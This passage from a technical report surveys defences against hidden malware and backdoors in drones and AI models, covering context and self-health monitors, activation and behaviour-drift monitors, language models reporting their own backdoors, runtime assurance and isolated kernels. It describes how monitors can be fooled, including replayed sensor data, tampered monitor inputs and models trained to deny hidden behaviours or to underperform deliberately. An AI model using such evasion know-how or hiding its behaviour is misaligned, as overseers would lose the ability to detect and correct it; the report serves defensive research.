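Natural conditions can also disrupt continuity. *On the Assessment of Sensitivity of Autonomous Vehicle Perception* (2026) tested perception of an altered stop sign and found that a small change in the sun's height could greatly affect the result. Under severe glare, the output became badly inconsistent from one moment to the next. A monitor that treats every inconsistency as an attack would therefore raise false alarms on bright evenings. Slowing the car might still be right, since the perception is unreliable whatever the cause.

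### Missions, maps and other vehicles

None of these checks would catch the line of code planted in the inspection drone's planner, which skips valve 12 when a particular radio code arrives. The drone would obey the laws of physics, its sensors would agree, and every object would move normally. To detect the fault, a monitor could compare the operator's list of valves with the pictures the drone took and where it took them on the map. If valve 12 has no picture and the map shows no obstacle near it, the monitor can flag the omission for explanation. The monitor has to get the list directly from the operator, because the planner could otherwise supply one without valve 12.

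Maps provide simpler limits, such as the boundary of the search-and-rescue drone's permitted area. Checking the drone's position against this boundary detects when it leaves, whatever the cause, with almost no false alarms if the position data is reliable. The check doesn't detect a drone photographing the wrong building inside the area.

When nobody can write down the mission rules, a monitor can try to learn them. Bezemskij (2017), in *Detecting Cyber-Physical Threats Against Autonomous Robotic Systems in Routine Missions*, built a robotic vehicle that records the normal behaviour of all its data sources on a routine mission, then looks for deviations. The tests included false network packets, a hostile device on the robot's own network, a magnet near its compass and a broken wheel. The results were promising for most of the attacks. The monitor treats every sensor as a stream of numbers,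 regardless of what it measures, which makes it easy to move to another robot but may make it less accurate than a specialised one. Bezemskij considers the method unsuitable for non-routine missions. It would suit a drone that inspects the same pipes every week much better than one that searches for survivors after an earthquake.

Other vehicles can also supply context, but a monitor has to check their reports first. *Resilient Supervisory Control of Autonomous Intersections in the Presence of Sensor Attacks* (2016) does this for a junction where a central controller directs the traffic. It calculates a residual, which is the distance between a vehicle's reported state and the nearest state it could physically have reached since its last report, and uses a cumulative-sum rule to determine when to raise an alarm. A reported jump of 30 metres in a tenth of a second would give a large residual,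 but a false path that was physically possible would give none.

*GCP* (2025) checks the detections that vehicles share with each other by comparing them with the receiving vehicle's own, taking into account how confident each detection is. A trained network also reconstructs how the scene should have moved, so that sudden changes stand out. The paper includes an attack that concentrates false objects in the victim's blind areas. This attack is hard for any such check to catch because the receiver has no detections of its own to compare in those areas, which is also where other vehicles' reports are most valuable.

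### How much of this evidence concerns embedded malware

Most of these experiments tested false inputs. Some researchers added code to the vehicle, but only to imitate outside interference. Choi and colleagues, for example, altered sensor values in software because they lacked the equipment to disturb the sensors with sound.

One widely reported military test involved something closer to an attack from within. According to Mobility Engineering Technology's *New Cyber Algorithm Shuts Down Malicious Robotic Attacks*, Australian researchers tested a monitor on a replica of a US Army ground vehicle. It prevented 99% of attacks, with a false-positive rate below 2%. But the attack was a known type in which an intruder intercepts and replaces messages on the network, and the researchers had trained a neural network to recognise it from the network traffic. This is closer to matching a signature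 than to contextual awareness, so we can infer little from the 99% figure about how the monitor would handle an unfamiliar kind of planted function.

In *Out of Control*, Dash, Karimibiuki and Pattabiraman (2019) tested hostile code inside the control software. The code caused undetected deviations of 8 to 15 metres on missions of 35 to 50 metres, and of more than 100 metres on a simulated 5-kilometre flight.

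| Experiment | What the attacker did | What the monitor depended on |
|---|---|---|
| Choi and colleagues | Falsified sensor readings, motor signals and control settings | An unaltered control program, which contained the monitor |
| Quinonez and colleagues | Falsified positioning, gyroscope, altitude and camera data | Unaltered monitoring software and at least one revealing signal |
| Man and colleagues | Showed misleading patterns to the camera | Trustworthy hardware and software throughout the vehicle |
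| Bezemskij | Injected packets, added a hostile device, disturbed the compass | A learning period without attacks |
| Australian ground-vehicle test | Intercepted and replaced network messages | Earlier examples of the same attack |
| Dash and colleagues | Ran hostile code in the control software | Honest data from that software |

The results on false inputs partly apply to embedded malware. If a planted function changes the motor commands, a monitor with its own sensors and its own copy of the controller's orders computes the same residual as if an outsider had interfered. A mission check would also work the same way whether the programmer was careless or hostile.

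Choi and colleagues assume that the attacker lacks at least one of three pieces of information: the vehicle's physical properties, its control settings or its current manoeuvre. But malware embedded in the control software may have access to all three, and can use them to keep its effects within the expected range. A buyer concerned about suppliers should therefore give more weight to the 2019 result than to the near-perfect detection rates against outsiders.

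### Plausible harm and unreliable context

A harmful action can look normal in context. Suppose the pressure in a pipe rises from its normal 6 bar to 9, but a yellow sticker makes a drone's gauge reader report 6. The reading is within the normal range and matches yesterday's, so it passes every continuity check. A second pressure sensor would expose the error, but plants often send a drone because the pipe has no second sensor.

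Software agents pose the same difficulty. If an agent assigned to summarise invoices tries to send them to an unknown server, the action is clearly outside its task. But if the agent's task is to pay the invoices, a payment into the wrong account looks like any other payment. To catch this, the monitor would need the supplier's true account number from a source the agent can't alter.

A monitor may also receive its information through compromised software. An article from CSIAC, a US defence information centre, describes a proposed monitor for the networks inside military platforms, which would check whether values stay within their usual ranges, change at plausible rates and keep their normal relations to one another. The article also lists attacks in which a compromised unit deliberately sends false data as part of the normal exchange. The monitor would not detect false values that pass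 all these checks.

Quinonez and colleagues put their monitor inside the PX4 autopilot, just before the step that sends commands to the motors. They say this is adequate against outside attackers. To protect against hostile modules as well, the monitor would have to read each sensor directly and be the only module allowed to command the motors. Otherwise a hostile module could use PX4's shared memory to change the monitor's inputs, its threshold or S itself.

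A richer situation model can hide the fact that a sensor has stopped working or that an attacker has blocked it. In 2015 the U.S. Air Force wanted such models to supply default values when data is missing. A default comes from the system's own expectations, so it will agree with them. If the monitor treats a default as a measurement, the residual will be close to zero even though the sensor is providing no data. The software therefore has to label every value as measured or assumed.

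The model of normal behaviour may itself be a learned component. PercepGuard and *AD²* both rely on neural networks, which can contain backdoors. If the supplier of the gauge reader also trained its monitor, one yellow sticker could trigger backdoors in both. Using a separate supplier for the monitor makes this less likely, although both suppliers may have started from the same public network or data.

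A learned baseline can be wrong even if nobody attacks the monitor, because malware may already be active during training. Bezemskij's vehicle learns what is normal during a period without attacks. If the drone's planner already skipped valve 12 on every training mission, the monitor would learn that skipping it is normal and would raise an alarm when somebody repaired the planner. Learned baselines are therefore better at detecting malicious functions that become active after training than those that have been active since delivery.

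Finally, a new situation can be harmless. A drone may carry a heavier camera, fly through smoke for the first time or take a detour round new scaffolding. Choi and colleagues accept that unusual manoeuvres and severe weather will cause alarms. That is reasonable for a research monitor, but emergencies are also unusual, and distracting an operator during one is most dangerous. The CSIAC article warns that too many nuisance alarms might lead operators to switch the monitor off, and suggests combining several observations to separate attacks from failures and new operating conditions. How the system should respond to an alarm that may be false is a separate design problem.

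### Context as a trigger

The information that helps a monitor can also help a hidden function activate at the right moment. If engineers give a planner ten more yes-or-no conditions, such as whether people are nearby or whether it is raining, it can distinguish about a thousand times as many situations, and a trigger can use any of them. If one of the learned situation categories envisaged in the 2015 report is "final approach to the target", a planted function can activate on that label instead of working out the moment from raw sensor data.

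Dash and colleagues point out that hostile code can stay dormant until a vehicle is on a critical mission. The more fully the software represents its mission, the more precisely an attacker can define "critical". Such a trigger may be harder for testers to recreate than one like a sticker, because they would have to reproduce the whole situation.

Engineers can limit this risk by giving each component only the context it needs. A gauge reader needs a picture of the dial, but not the date, the drone's location or the customer's name. A separate monitor can receive all the mission data without passing it to the gauge reader. This works less well for the planner, which needs the map, the weather, the battery level and the mission to choose a safe route. Those inputs include most of the information that a well-designed trigger would use.

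## Self-health monitoring: what a system can learn by checking itself

A false pressure reading can be consistent with everything a drone observes around it. But the cause is inside the drone, where self-health monitoring looks for it.

In a 2015 design guideline, the U.S. Air Force set goals for self-health monitoring but gave no methods for meeting them. Under the guideline, a system should record how old and how reliable its data is. It should monitor its communications channels, stored knowledge and applications for cyber breaches, inconsistent commands and violations of the assumptions behind the design. It should also check consistency "at more abstract levels" than database integrity, as health monitors for flight management systems do. On an inspection drone, such checks might show that the planner is using a map three seconds out of date, that two commands contradict each other,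 or that the battery estimate has risen in mid-flight.

In *Self-aware Cyber-Physical Systems*, Bellman, Landauer and colleagues describe a more ambitious aim, a computer that builds and uses knowledge of its own state, behaviour and goals. They stress that such computers often have little memory, processing power or energy to spare. Their examples include a Mars rover and an implanted insulin pump. A monitor that runs easily in a data centre may not fit on a drone's flight controller.

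A self-health monitor compares its measurements with a baseline, a record of the system's normal state or behaviour. How much the monitor can detect depends on what it measures and where the baseline came from.

### Built-in tests and watchdog timers

The simplest monitors check whether the computer works at all. In a built-in test at start-up, the computer writes known values to its memory, reads them back, and checks that each sensor responds within limits the designers chose. The test takes a few seconds and ends in a pass or a fault code.

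A watchdog timer monitors the software for the rest of the flight. It is a small circuit that counts down, say from 100 milliseconds, and restarts the computer if the count reaches zero. The software resets the count in time unless it has frozen. A check of this kind exposed a fault in NASA's Mars Pathfinder lander in July 1997. A low-priority task was delaying an important one, and the computer restarted each time the important task missed its deadline. Engineers reproduced the fault on Earth and sent the lander a correction.

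Neither monitor would catch the planted line of code that makes the drone's planner skip valve 12, because the line runs in less than a microsecond and leaves the computer working normally.

### Hashes, secure boot and remote attestation

A hash check tests whether the stored software has changed since it was approved. A hash function turns a file of any size into a short number, often 256 bits long, and changing a single weight produces a completely different number. The operator stores the approved file's hash as the baseline, and the monitor later recalculates the hash and compares the two. An accidental change has about one chance in 10^77 of leaving a 256-bit hash the same. At 500 megabytes a second, the check takes about 0.1 milliseconds for PX4's 50-kilobyte neural controller and about a minute for a language model with 14 billion two-byte weights.

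Malware that controls the computer could return the expected hash, so the check has to start from something malware can't change. Secure boot starts from a small program built permanently into the chip. It verifies the next program's digital signature before running it, and each program does the same for the one after it, up to the autopilot. A flaw in any signed program can let malware bypass these checks. In 2023 the security company ESET analysed BlackLotus, malware that got past secure boot on fully updated Windows 11 computers. It installed an old start-up program that had a known flaw but a still-valid signature.

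Remote attestation sends the result to a verifier outside the drone, such as a ground station. The ground station sends the drone a fresh random number. A protected chip on the drone signs this number together with the hashes it recorded at start-up, and the ground station compares the hashes with its own list. The random number prevents malware from replaying an earlier answer. *Architectural Backdoors in Deep Learning* (Childress, Collyer and Knapp, 2025) includes cryptographic attestation of trained models among its proposals for future defences.

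These checks usually examine files as they load. Since PX4's modules share memory, a malicious module could alter the neural controller's weights after start-up without changing the stored file. Repeating the hash on the copy in memory would catch a lasting change, but could miss one that the module reverses within a second.

### Timing, power and control flow

How long a program takes, how much power it uses and which instructions it executes can also reveal malware. The backdoor in XZ Utils, for example, was discovered because it slowed logins.

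A timing monitor records how long each task normally takes and raises an alarm when a task falls outside that range. A power monitor does the same with electric current, and can run on a separate device. Clark, Ransford and colleagues (2013) built a power monitor called WattsUpDoc for medical equipment, which often can't run antivirus software. It detected known malware with at least 94% accuracy and unfamiliar malware with at least 85%. A drone would be harder to monitor this way, because its motors draw far more current than its computer and the amount varies with the wind. The monitor would have to measure the computer's current separately.

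A program's control flow is the order in which its instructions run. Before a flight, a tool can list every jump the compiled program may make between instructions, and a monitor can then stop the program if it makes any other jump. *Control-Flow Integrity* (Abadi, Budiu and colleagues, 2005) reports an average slowdown of 16% on a standard set of test programs. The method works against an intruder who diverts a program into code it should not reach at that point, but not against the line that skips valve 12, because that jump is in the compiled planner and the tool will list it as permitted.

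The monitor could instead learn its list from recorded flights. The planted jump would then cause an alarm when the radio code arrived, because it would not have occurred in those flights. But a jump to an emergency landing routine that the drone had never needed before would also cause an alarm.

A backdoor in the weights is harder to detect with any of these measurements. The gauge reader does the same multiplications and additions in the same order on every picture, whether or not a yellow sticker is present. Only the numbers differ, so the monitor has to examine them.

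### Monitoring a network's activations

Vyas, Hicks and Mavroudis (2024), in *Mitigating Deep Reinforcement Learning Backdoors in the Neural Activation Space*, monitored the activations of agents trained by reinforcement learning. They first showed why cleaning an agent's input may not be enough. An earlier defence, which filters out unfamiliar features, had removed a white square used as a trigger in the Atari game Breakout. It failed to remove a trigger that looked like a normal part of the game, a missing tile in the wall. The defence also took several days to run, longer than training the agent.

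For their own monitor, the researchers trained an agent on a lava-crossing game like TrojAI's, with a backdoor that made it walk into the lava when extra lava squares formed a cross. They recorded the activations of 64 neurons over 10,000 episodes without the trigger to set a normal range for each neuron. In the best version of the monitor, the range excluded the lowest and highest 2% of recorded values. An average of about 2.6 of the 64 neurons are therefore outside their range at any moment even when nothing is wrong, so the monitor raises an alarm only if the number of abnormal activations exceeds a threshold.

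This version detected 92% of episodes with the trigger and raised false alarms on 3% of the others, with very little extra computing. The result is probably optimistic because Vyas and colleagues tried nine sets of ranges with 80 thresholds each and reported the best combination. A user who has never seen the trigger can't choose the best combination this way. They also didn't test the monitor against an attacker who trains the agent to keep its activations normal. But unlike a probe trained on triggered inputs, the monitor requires no examples of the trigger, so someone who has just received a suspect agent could use it.

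### Monitoring drift in an agent's choices

Yu, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *BehaviorGuard*, monitor what an agent chooses to do instead of its internal activity. An agent in an Atari game gives each possible action a probability. From clean runs, the monitor learns the mean μ and standard deviation σ of each action's probability. At every step it calculates a drift score:

D = ½ × the sum over all actions of ((p − μ) / σ)²

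Here p is the action's current probability. Suppose a drone gives, on average, "left" a probability of 0.2, "straight" 0.7 and "right" 0.1, with standard deviations of 0.05, 0.1 and 0.05. If the probabilities at one step are 0.25, 0.6 and 0.15, each is one standard deviation from its mean and D is 1.5. If a trigger changes them to 0.05, 0.2 and 0.75, they are 3, 5 and 13 standard deviations away, and D is 101.5.

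The monitor combines the average drift over a run with the share of steps with rare scores. It flags a run if the combined score exceeds the 95th percentile for clean runs, so about 5% of clean runs will cause a false alarm. The ROC-AUC was above 0.90 in all four Atari games that Yu and colleagues tested. In three two-player contests, where the opponent's moves were the trigger, the monitor detected 88% to 92% of triggered episodes at a false-positive rate of 1%. Without an extra measure of how abruptly the drift changes, detection fell to between 45% and 52%, because an opponent's moves also affect how a clean agent behaves.

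Recording the baseline took 19 minutes. Running 1,000 episodes took about 16 minutes with the monitor and 14 without it, a slowdown of 18%. A rival method that reconstructs the trigger and retrains the agent took nearly seven hours.

BehaviorGuard also corrects the agent. If drift persists for five steps, BehaviorGuard replaces about half of the agent's actions with the usual action for that moment in a clean run. In Breakout, this raised the average score under attack from 33 to 518, above the agent's normal score of 445. But the program selects the replacement by elapsed time, without checking the state of the game. A drone corrected this way could hit a wall by turning left 40 seconds into a flight because it usually turns left then.

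The correction was also less consistent against attacks that caused scattered errors than against those that pushed the agent towards a particular action. A planner that makes one wrong choice in a long inspection would therefore be hard to correct. Yu and colleagues acknowledge that the baseline may need recalibration when conditions change, and they leave for future work the case of attackers who deliberately limit drift.

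### The baseline problem

Suppose an operator approves the gauge reader's weights on Monday and stores their hash. If an intruder alters the file on Wednesday, the next check will report a mismatch. But if the supplier had trained the yellow-sticker backdoor into the weights a month earlier, the operator stored the hash of a backdoored file, and the check will report a match on every flight.

A network can pass careful approval and still be compromised. Childress and colleagues describe how an attacker can add a hidden branch to a network's design, or corrupt the compiler or the tool that exports the finished network to another format. In a study they cite, only 37% of professional reviewers noticed such a branch. After the researchers reset all the weights and retrained the network on clean data, attacks using the branch still succeeded 96.2% of the time, compared with less than 2% for an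 ordinary backdoor in the weights. A buyer could therefore retrain a network and hash the result, and later checks would confirm only that the compromised design had not changed.

Monitors that learn from recorded behaviour can avoid this problem if the malware is dormant during the recording, as the lava-crossing agent's backdoor was. But if a trigger makes more than 2% of a neuron's recorded values unusually high, the neuron's normal range extends upward to include some of them. An attacker with access to the recording flights could do this with a few stickers.

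Drift monitoring has a similar weakness. Yu and colleagues found that a backdoor slightly changes an agent's choices even without the trigger. That change could reveal a backdoor that was present from the start, but only if the baseline comes from a clean agent. A buyer who has only the suspect agent would record its altered choices as normal and could detect only the further change when the trigger appears.

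| Monitor | Where the baseline comes from | Can it catch malware present from the start? | Can it catch malware added later? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Built-in test, watchdog timer | Designers' limits | Only if it disables or delays something | Only if it disables or delays something |
| Hash, secure boot, attestation | Approved files | No | Yes, if it changes a file that the monitor checks |
| Control flow, listed from the program | The compiled program | No | Yes, if it causes a jump that is not on the list |
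| Timing, power, or control flow learned from runs | Recorded operation | Yes, if it was dormant during recording and has a measurable effect | Yes, if it has a measurable effect |
| Activations | Recorded runs without the trigger | Yes, if it later causes unusual activations | Yes, if it causes unusual activations |
| Drift in choices | Recorded clean runs | Yes, if it changes the choices enough | Yes, if it changes the choices enough |

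An operator can combine a hash check with an activation monitor. The hash check shows that nobody has replaced the network since its activations were recorded, so the recording still applies to the network in use. The activation monitor can then check for a backdoor that was already in the approved file.

### The independence problem

A monitor can fail at the same time as the system it checks. A shared supplier or training set can put matching backdoors in both, and malware that controls a shared processor can alter both.

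Stuxnet, the malware that damaged uranium centrifuges in Iran, exploited such a dependence. *To Kill a Centrifuge* (Langner, 2013) describes how it infected a plant's industrial controllers, recorded 21 seconds of normal sensor readings, and replayed them in a loop during the attack. A monitor that received its readings through those controllers would have detected nothing wrong. Stuxnet also tampered with the software that engineers used to read programs back from the controllers, so that they saw the original code. A hash calculated through that software would have matched the original code's hash.

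A monitor could look for replayed sensor readings, since the noise in real readings rarely repeats exactly. But malware can add fresh noise to old readings. A sensor with its own wiring and computer is a more reliable remedy, because malware in the controller can't reach it.

Separate computers are not enough if their programmers make the same mistakes. Knight and Leveson (1986) tested this in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multiversion Programming*. Students at two American universities separately wrote 27 programs that decide whether to launch an interceptor missile, all from the same specification. Knight and Leveson ran each program on a million test cases. The programs were good, and six never failed. But two or more programs failed on the same case 1,255 times, compared with about 126 expected if the failures had been independent. In two cases, eight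 programs failed together.

Shared mistakes can greatly reduce the value of a monitor. Suppose a planner and its monitor are each wrong on one input in 1,000. If their errors are independent, both are wrong on one input in a million. If half of the planner's errors also mislead the monitor, both are wrong on one input in 2,000, which is 500 times as often. The students made their errors by accident, but an attacker who can tamper with both programs can make them fail together every time.

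Activation monitors are particularly hard to separate from the network they monitor, because they need its internal values. If the drone's main processor supplies those values, malware on that processor can falsify them. The operator can instead run a second copy of the network on the monitor's own processor and feed it the same images directly from the camera. This roughly doubles the computation. Both copies would contain any backdoor in the weights, but malware on the main processor could no longer hide the backdoor's activity from the monitor.

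### Whether a language model can report its own backdoor

Asking a language model whether it has a backdoor is the least independent check, because the weights that contain the backdoor also produce the answer. Researchers have tried it anyway, because models can sometimes describe behaviour they learned in training even when the training examples contain no description of it.

In *Tell Me About Yourself*, Betley, Bao and colleagues (2025) trained models on examples of risky choices that never mentioned risk, and the models then described themselves as risk-seeking. Other models had a backdoor that led them to make risky choices only when a trigger was present. When asked, without the trigger, whether their behaviour depended on some unusual feature of a message, these models were more likely than models without a backdoor to answer yes. But by default they could not name the trigger. Their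 training examples went from trigger to behaviour, and language models often fail to learn such a connection in reverse.

Even a model's report of whether it has a backdoor is unreliable. *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning* (Wang, Engels and colleagues, 2025) repeated the backdoor experiment on a smaller model, Gemma 3 12B. The backdoor worked on nearly all new examples, but the trained model was less accurate at reporting it than the original model had been. Models also tend to answer yes when asked a yes-or-no question about whether they have detected something (*Sleight of Word Benchmark*, 2026), so an inspector has to put the same question to a clean model for comparison.

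A model's answers about itself may leave out information that its network contains. In *Latent Introspection (2026)*, researchers altered a model's activations to add a concept and then asked the model about it. The model's intermediate layers contained signs that it had detected the change, even when its answers did not. An inspector might therefore learn more from a model's activations than from its answers.

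#### Naming the trigger

In *From Poisoned to Aware*, Shen, Cheng and colleagues (2025) measured how closely a model's best guess at its trigger matched the real one, on a scale from 0 to 1. Two ordinary backdoored models scored 0. Training them on reversed examples, which go from the response back to the prompt, raised the scores only to 0.02 and 0.04, even with 200 guesses per question. Shen and colleagues note that Betley and colleagues had more success with reversed examples on larger models and simpler backdoors.

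They then added reinforcement learning. The model proposes a trigger, and a program adds it to ten requests and rewards the model according to how often the trigger works, with a bonus for short triggers. In one run the true trigger was the word "SUDO". An early guess, "fake weight loss drug", earned a reward of 0.09. A later one contained "SUDO" followed by a meaningless string and earned 0.83. Finally the model proposed "SUDO" alone and earned 0.98. Across five kinds of backdoor, the trained models reached average scores between 0.54 and 1.00. A filter that looked for the recovered triggers then distinguished inputs containing a trigger from ordinary ones with an average accuracy of 95.6%.

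This method depends on search at least as much as on self-knowledge, because a program tests each guess. Many buyers can't meet its two requirements. The inspector has to know what harm the backdoor causes in order to reward the right guesses, and needs the poisoned training data to make the reversed examples. The method is therefore better suited to a company that trained a model on data from untrusted users than to a customer who received only the weights.

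#### Describing the effect

Other researchers ask the model what it does, without requiring it to name the trigger. In *Introspection Adapters*, Shenoy, Yang and colleagues (2026) planted known behaviours in hundreds of copies of a language model. They then trained an adapter, a small set of extra weights, to make each copy describe its own behaviour. They tested it on 56 other models that had hidden behaviours and had been further trained to deny them. An AI investigator with the adapter, allowed ten guesses per attempt, identified the behaviour in 59% of attempts, compared with 53% for the next-best tool.

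The adapter could detect a backdoor's effect without finding its trigger. It was tested on nine models that had learned to comply with harmful requests written in a cipher. With five guesses per attempt, it correctly reported in 58% of attempts that a model would comply with harmful requests, but it never mentioned the cipher. An operator would learn that the model was dangerous but not which messages to block.

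The reports also have the baseline problem. Shenoy and colleagues trained the adapter to describe behaviours added to a particular original model. When they added either of two test behaviours after the adapter's training, 22% to 26% of answers described it. When the behaviour was already in the original model, the rate fell to between 8% and 10%. The adapter may have learned to treat some of the original model's behaviour as normal.

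False reports are also common. The adapter reported deliberate underperformance in 33% of its answers on two models that did deliberately underperform, and in 16% of its answers on comparable models that did not. One such report therefore only about doubles the odds that a model is deliberately underperforming.

Kutsyk and Zieliński (2026), in *Revealing Hidden Model Behaviors with Task-Specific Self-Reports*, reduced false reports by training a separate adapter for each suspect model, using the data that had given the model its hidden behaviour. They compared this method with the earlier one on seven models with hidden behaviours and one without. With their adapters, at least one of five answers gave a correct description for 66% of questions, compared with 39% for the earlier method. The share of answers that described a wrong behaviour fell from 59% to 29%.

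The researchers also checked whether their adapter was merely summarising the training data. They used a model that was being trained with a backdoor, which made it switch to French when it saw a rare code word. While the backdoor still worked poorly, at most 8% of questions led to a correct report, even though the adapter already had all the data. Once the backdoor worked well, more than half did. This is good evidence that the reports reflect what the model has learned. However, a report counted as correct if it mentioned the switch to French, even if it didn't identify the code word that causes it.

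Self-description can also be easy to change. *Minimal and Mechanistic Conditions for Behavioral Self-Awareness in LLMs (2025)* found that a very small adapter in a single layer was enough to produce it. An attacker who controls the training might be able to suppress it just as easily. An inspector can test a trigger named in a model's answer by adding it to a hundred harmless requests, but has no similar way to check an answer that the model has no trigger.

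## Limiting the harm from malware that was not found

Even if testing, inspection and monitoring all miss a hidden function in a drone, engineers can still limit what it does once it becomes active. A simple, trusted controller can take over before the drone breaks a safety limit, and a well-designed system can confine hostile code to the component that contains it. If somebody later finds the malware, engineers can also try to remove it.

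### Runtime assurance

Runtime assurance lets a complex controller fly a drone as long as a simpler, trusted backup could still keep it safe. The complex controller might be a learned policy or a planner from an outside supplier. Many times a second, a safety monitor compares the drone's position and speed with written limits. If the drone is about to reach a state from which it could no longer stay within those limits, a switch disconnects the complex controller and connects the backup, which may do no more than brake and hover. Engineers then have to verify only the monitor, the switch and the backup.

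Lui Sha and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University developed this arrangement in the 1990s as the Simplex architecture. They wanted to let engineers upgrade a running system's control software without risking an accident if the new version had a bug. It also works against malware, because the switching rule depends on the drone's position and speed, regardless of what caused them.

#### Stopping at a boundary

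Suppose a drone is flying towards the edge of its permitted area at v = 8 metres per second, and its backup controller can brake at B = 4 metres per second squared. The reaction time T is 0.5 seconds, which includes the wait for the monitor's next check, the switch to the backup controller and the time the drone takes to tilt. If the drone holds its speed during that half-second, it covers 4 metres before braking and 8 metres while braking, so it needs 12 metres to stop.

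This is too optimistic if the controller is hostile, because it can use the half-second to accelerate. If A is the greatest acceleration it can command, the monitor has to allow for a distance of

vT + ½AT² + (v + AT)² / (2B)

With A = 4 metres per second squared, the drone reaches 10 metres per second before it starts to brake, and the total distance is 4 + 0.5 + 12.5 = 17 metres. If the backup takes control 20 metres from the boundary, the drone stops at least 3 metres inside it.

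That 3-metre margin has to cover everything the formula leaves out. A position error of 1 metre reduces it to 2 metres. A tailwind that weakens the braking to 3 metres per second squared raises the stopping distance to about 21 metres, so the drone crosses the boundary. The guarantee therefore holds only for the wind, weight and sensor errors that the engineers allowed for.

The margin also reduces the area a drone can use. On a square site 100 metres across, a drone that has to stay 20 metres from every edge at full speed can fly that fast over only 36% of the site. At 2 metres per second the formula gives a margin of 3.5 metres, so a rule that takes speed into account lets a slow drone work much closer to the edge.

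Runtime assurance guarantees only the limits that somebody has written down. Limits on speed and location would not stop a planner from skipping valve 12, or a gauge reader from reporting a safe pressure when it sees a yellow sticker. Ordinary code can limit a software agent in a similar way, for example by restricting its payments to $500 a day and to suppliers on a list. An agent with a backdoor could not then empty the account, but it could still pay the wrong supplier on the list.

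#### The current standard

ASTM F3269-21, *Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Behavior of Aircraft Systems* (2021), is the current aviation standard for this design. It describes the monitor, the switch and the backup, which it calls the recovery function, and adds an input manager for the data they use. ASTM developed it with uncrewed aircraft in mind. The appendices work through several examples, including ground-collision avoidance and a machine-learning autopilot.

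The standard lets a manufacturer use a complex function that it can't certify by traditional methods, including a commercial product whose source code is unavailable. That suits a buyer who can't rule out a hidden function. The standard is also meant to let manufacturers upgrade the complex function after certification with few changes to the approval. An update containing malware could therefore reach the aircraft with little new review, and safety would then depend on the monitor and the backup.

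The ASTM standard does not cover the integration of hardware and software. This is a significant omission for security because hostile code in the complex controller could disable the monitor or the switch if the controller and monitor share memory, as PX4's modules do.

### Isolating components on a verified core

The kernel is the part of an operating system that controls access to memory and hardware. The small kernel seL4 gives each component its own memory and lets components communicate only through the connections in the system's design. Its developers have a machine-checked proof that the kernel's code meets its specification and enforces this isolation.

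DARPA, the US military's research agency, tested the approach in a programme called High-Assurance Cyber Military Systems (HACMS). *A Formal Approach to Constructing Secure Air Vehicle Software* (Cofer, Gacek and colleagues, 2018) describes the work on a small commercial quadcopter and on Boeing's Unmanned Little Bird, a 32-foot helicopter that can fly itself. At the start, a red team of professional attackers easily took over the quadcopter. It also compromised the helicopter within an hour, through configuration and memory problems in third-party components.

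The researchers then rebuilt much of the software. They modelled which components could communicate, proved security properties of the model, and automatically generated the code that connects the components from it. They also rewrote critical components in a language that prevents common memory errors. On each aircraft, seL4 ran on the mission computer, which communicates with the ground. The camera software remained untrusted and ran in its own partition.

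The red team had the design documents, the models, the results of the analysis, the source code and the compiled programs. Fisher's *Formal Methods at Scale* reports that the team assessed the vehicles at the start and after each of three 18-month phases. According to DARPA's case study *HACMS*, the red team had six weeks to attack the rebuilt helicopter. When its first attacks failed, DARPA gave it access to the camera's partition. The team could not get out of the partition or disrupt anything beyond it. DARPA repeated the test in flight with two pilots on board, who noticed no difference in how the helicopter flew.

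Two of the in-flight attacks resembled ways that embedded malware gets into a system. In one, a compromised maintenance device in a USB socket injected a virus meant to spread from the data-logging software and disable the camera. In the other, which imitated a supply chain attack, hostile code in the camera software tried to change the helicopter's waypoints to send it into forbidden airspace. Cofer and colleagues report that the final software stopped both attacks.

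An attacker could still do damage inside the partition. In a demonstration on the quadcopter, attackers crashed the camera software by starting a program that endlessly copies itself. The rest of the drone kept working, and the operator restarted the camera within seconds.

HACMS is better evidence about embedded malware than most monitoring experiments, because the hostile code was already on board. But that code was in a component that did not need to control the flight. A planner must be able to set waypoints, so isolating it would not stop it from leaving out valve 12. The kernel also does not check whether a permitted message is true. The quadcopter's camera partition could send the rest of the system only the boxes it drew around objects, but a backdoored detector could draw false boxes.

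#### What the proofs assumed

Cofer and colleagues treated every command from an authorised user as legitimate, even one that would crash the aircraft. An attacker who steals an authorised user's identity can therefore do anything that user can. The researchers also accepted that nobody can prevent radio jamming. The helicopter's flight computer used a commercial operating system without a proof. They considered this acceptable because the mission computer shielded it from the outside.

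seL4's *What the Proofs Assume* lists the assumptions behind the kernel proof. The hardware has to work correctly, and nobody may have tampered with it. About 340 lines of low-level instructions (in the version for ARM processors) and 1,200 lines of start-up code have to be correct. Devices that can write directly to memory must not overwrite the kernel. The proof that secrets do not leak does not cover leaks through timing. A malicious chip from a supplier is therefore outside the proof, even if every line of the kernel is sound.

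DARPA writes that nobody has yet hacked the system. The red team was more cautious in its final report, which called the vehicles "resilient against most forms of attack". The team found no exploitable vulnerabilities in the rebuilt parts.

The main drawback was the amount of rewriting. On the quadcopter, the researchers rewrote about 80,000 of 100,000 lines of code. Putting existing software into a partition as is takes less work. Collins Aerospace (2025) presented an integration of this kind on seL4 that needed no changes to the source code. This protects other partitions from the existing software, but it does not protect that software's modules from one another.

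### Redundancy from different suppliers

A buyer can also arrange the system so that one compromised component is not enough to cause harm. The Defense Science Board's *Cyber Supply Chain* (2017) describes a general design that sends each input to 2t + 1 copies of a component and takes a majority vote, so an attacker has to compromise t + 1 of them. With three copies (t = 1), the attacker has to compromise two. According to the Board, the cost of the system rises faster than the number of copies.

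The benefit depends on the copies being independent. Suppose an inspection company buys gauge readers from three suppliers, and each reader has a 10% chance of containing a backdoor that the same attacker can trigger. If these chances are independent, the attacker has a 2.8% chance of controlling at least two readers. If all three suppliers also started from the same public network, and that network has a 5% chance of containing a backdoor that survives their training, the attacker's chance rises to about 7.7%. Knight and Leveson's experiment showed that even separate teams can make the same mistakes.

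The Board suggests buying similar parts from separate producers, commissioning different designs, and making blind purchases. It also discusses programs that automatically generate many versions of the same software, which behave the same way but are arranged differently inside. These versions make it harder for an intruder to exploit one memory error everywhere. They do not help against the line that skips valve 12, because every version preserves that behaviour.

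Voting also works only if a program can compare the answers. Three gauge readers should report nearly the same pressure, but three sound planners may choose different routes. The company could instead check each planner's route against the list of valves, which costs less but catches only the errors that the check covers.

### Signatures, provenance and updates

A digital signature lets a buyer check that a file is the one the supplier released. The supplier signs the file's hash with a secret key, and the buyer verifies the signature with the matching public key. A provenance record adds the file's history, such as the data and training program used to make it, the people who approved it and the companies that handled it.

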